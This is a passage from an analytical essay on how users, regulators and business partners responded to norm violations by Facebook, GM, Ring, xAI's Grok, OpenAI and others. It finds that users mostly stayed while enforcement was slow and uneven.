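These cases don't support the idea that users leave most readily when they are the victims themselves. The most visible departures came from ChatGPT users whom the Pentagon deal had not harmed, while most of the people whose data Facebook had mishandled stayed. But leaving was much easier for ChatGPT users, who could switch in a few minutes, than for Facebook users, who might lose touch with their friends.

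People who aren't a company's customers can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. A woman whose photograph Grok altered had no xAI subscription to cancel, so she needed a regulator, a court or the police. Hugging Face was in a similar position. The central complaint in the California Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

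Secrecy affected companies' legal risk more than it affected use of their products, because a company that breaks a norm openly is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC's cases against Facebook and GM both relied on claims that the company had misled its customers, and California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it.

But a company can also be open without people noticing. Ring announced Search Party in September 2025 and sent several emails about it to tens of millions of customers, and Siminoff told pogueman that nobody objected. Five months later, the advertisement showed the feature to nearly 125 million people, and there was an outcry. Ring could learn very little from the earlier silence about what people would accept, because most people had probably never pictured a street full of cameras searching for something.

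Users mostly stayed whatever the company did, so it is hard to tell whether a good response keeps them. A good response did not prevent legal action either. GM had ended its programme nine months before the FTC acted, and OpenAI had published its report and paused training twice before California sued.

### Do users stay while governments and partners act?

The first half of this pattern holds up fairly well. There is no evidence of a large and lasting loss of users in any of the six cases, though there are no figures for Ring and only poor ones for GM. But keeping users is weak evidence of approval. Facebook is the clearest example, since its users' trust fell by about two-thirds while its audience grew.

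Government enforcement was less reliable. Regulators or prosecutors took formal action over Facebook, GM, Grok and Hugging Face, but sometimes only after a year or more. In the Pentagon case, the government was the customer, and it punished the company that had refused. The Pentagon also welcomed Grok while other governments were blocking it. Governments want things from AI companies too, and benefits can make them, like the public, more tolerant of norm violations.

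Partners acted mainly when they had little to lose. GM stopped sharing data with LexisNexis and Verisk, but Facebook's advertisers soon came back, and OpenAI's investors were discussing a higher valuation within three months of the break-in. The cities that dropped Flock are a better example of partners acting on principle, but they were few, and their elected governments had to answer to angry residents.

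Cambridge Analytica itself fits the pattern worst. It closed in May 2018, less than two months after the story broke, saying the coverage had driven away virtually all its customers. Those customers were political campaigns and businesses, not members of the public. They could hire another consultancy, and they could have lost votes or customers of their own by being seen with this one.
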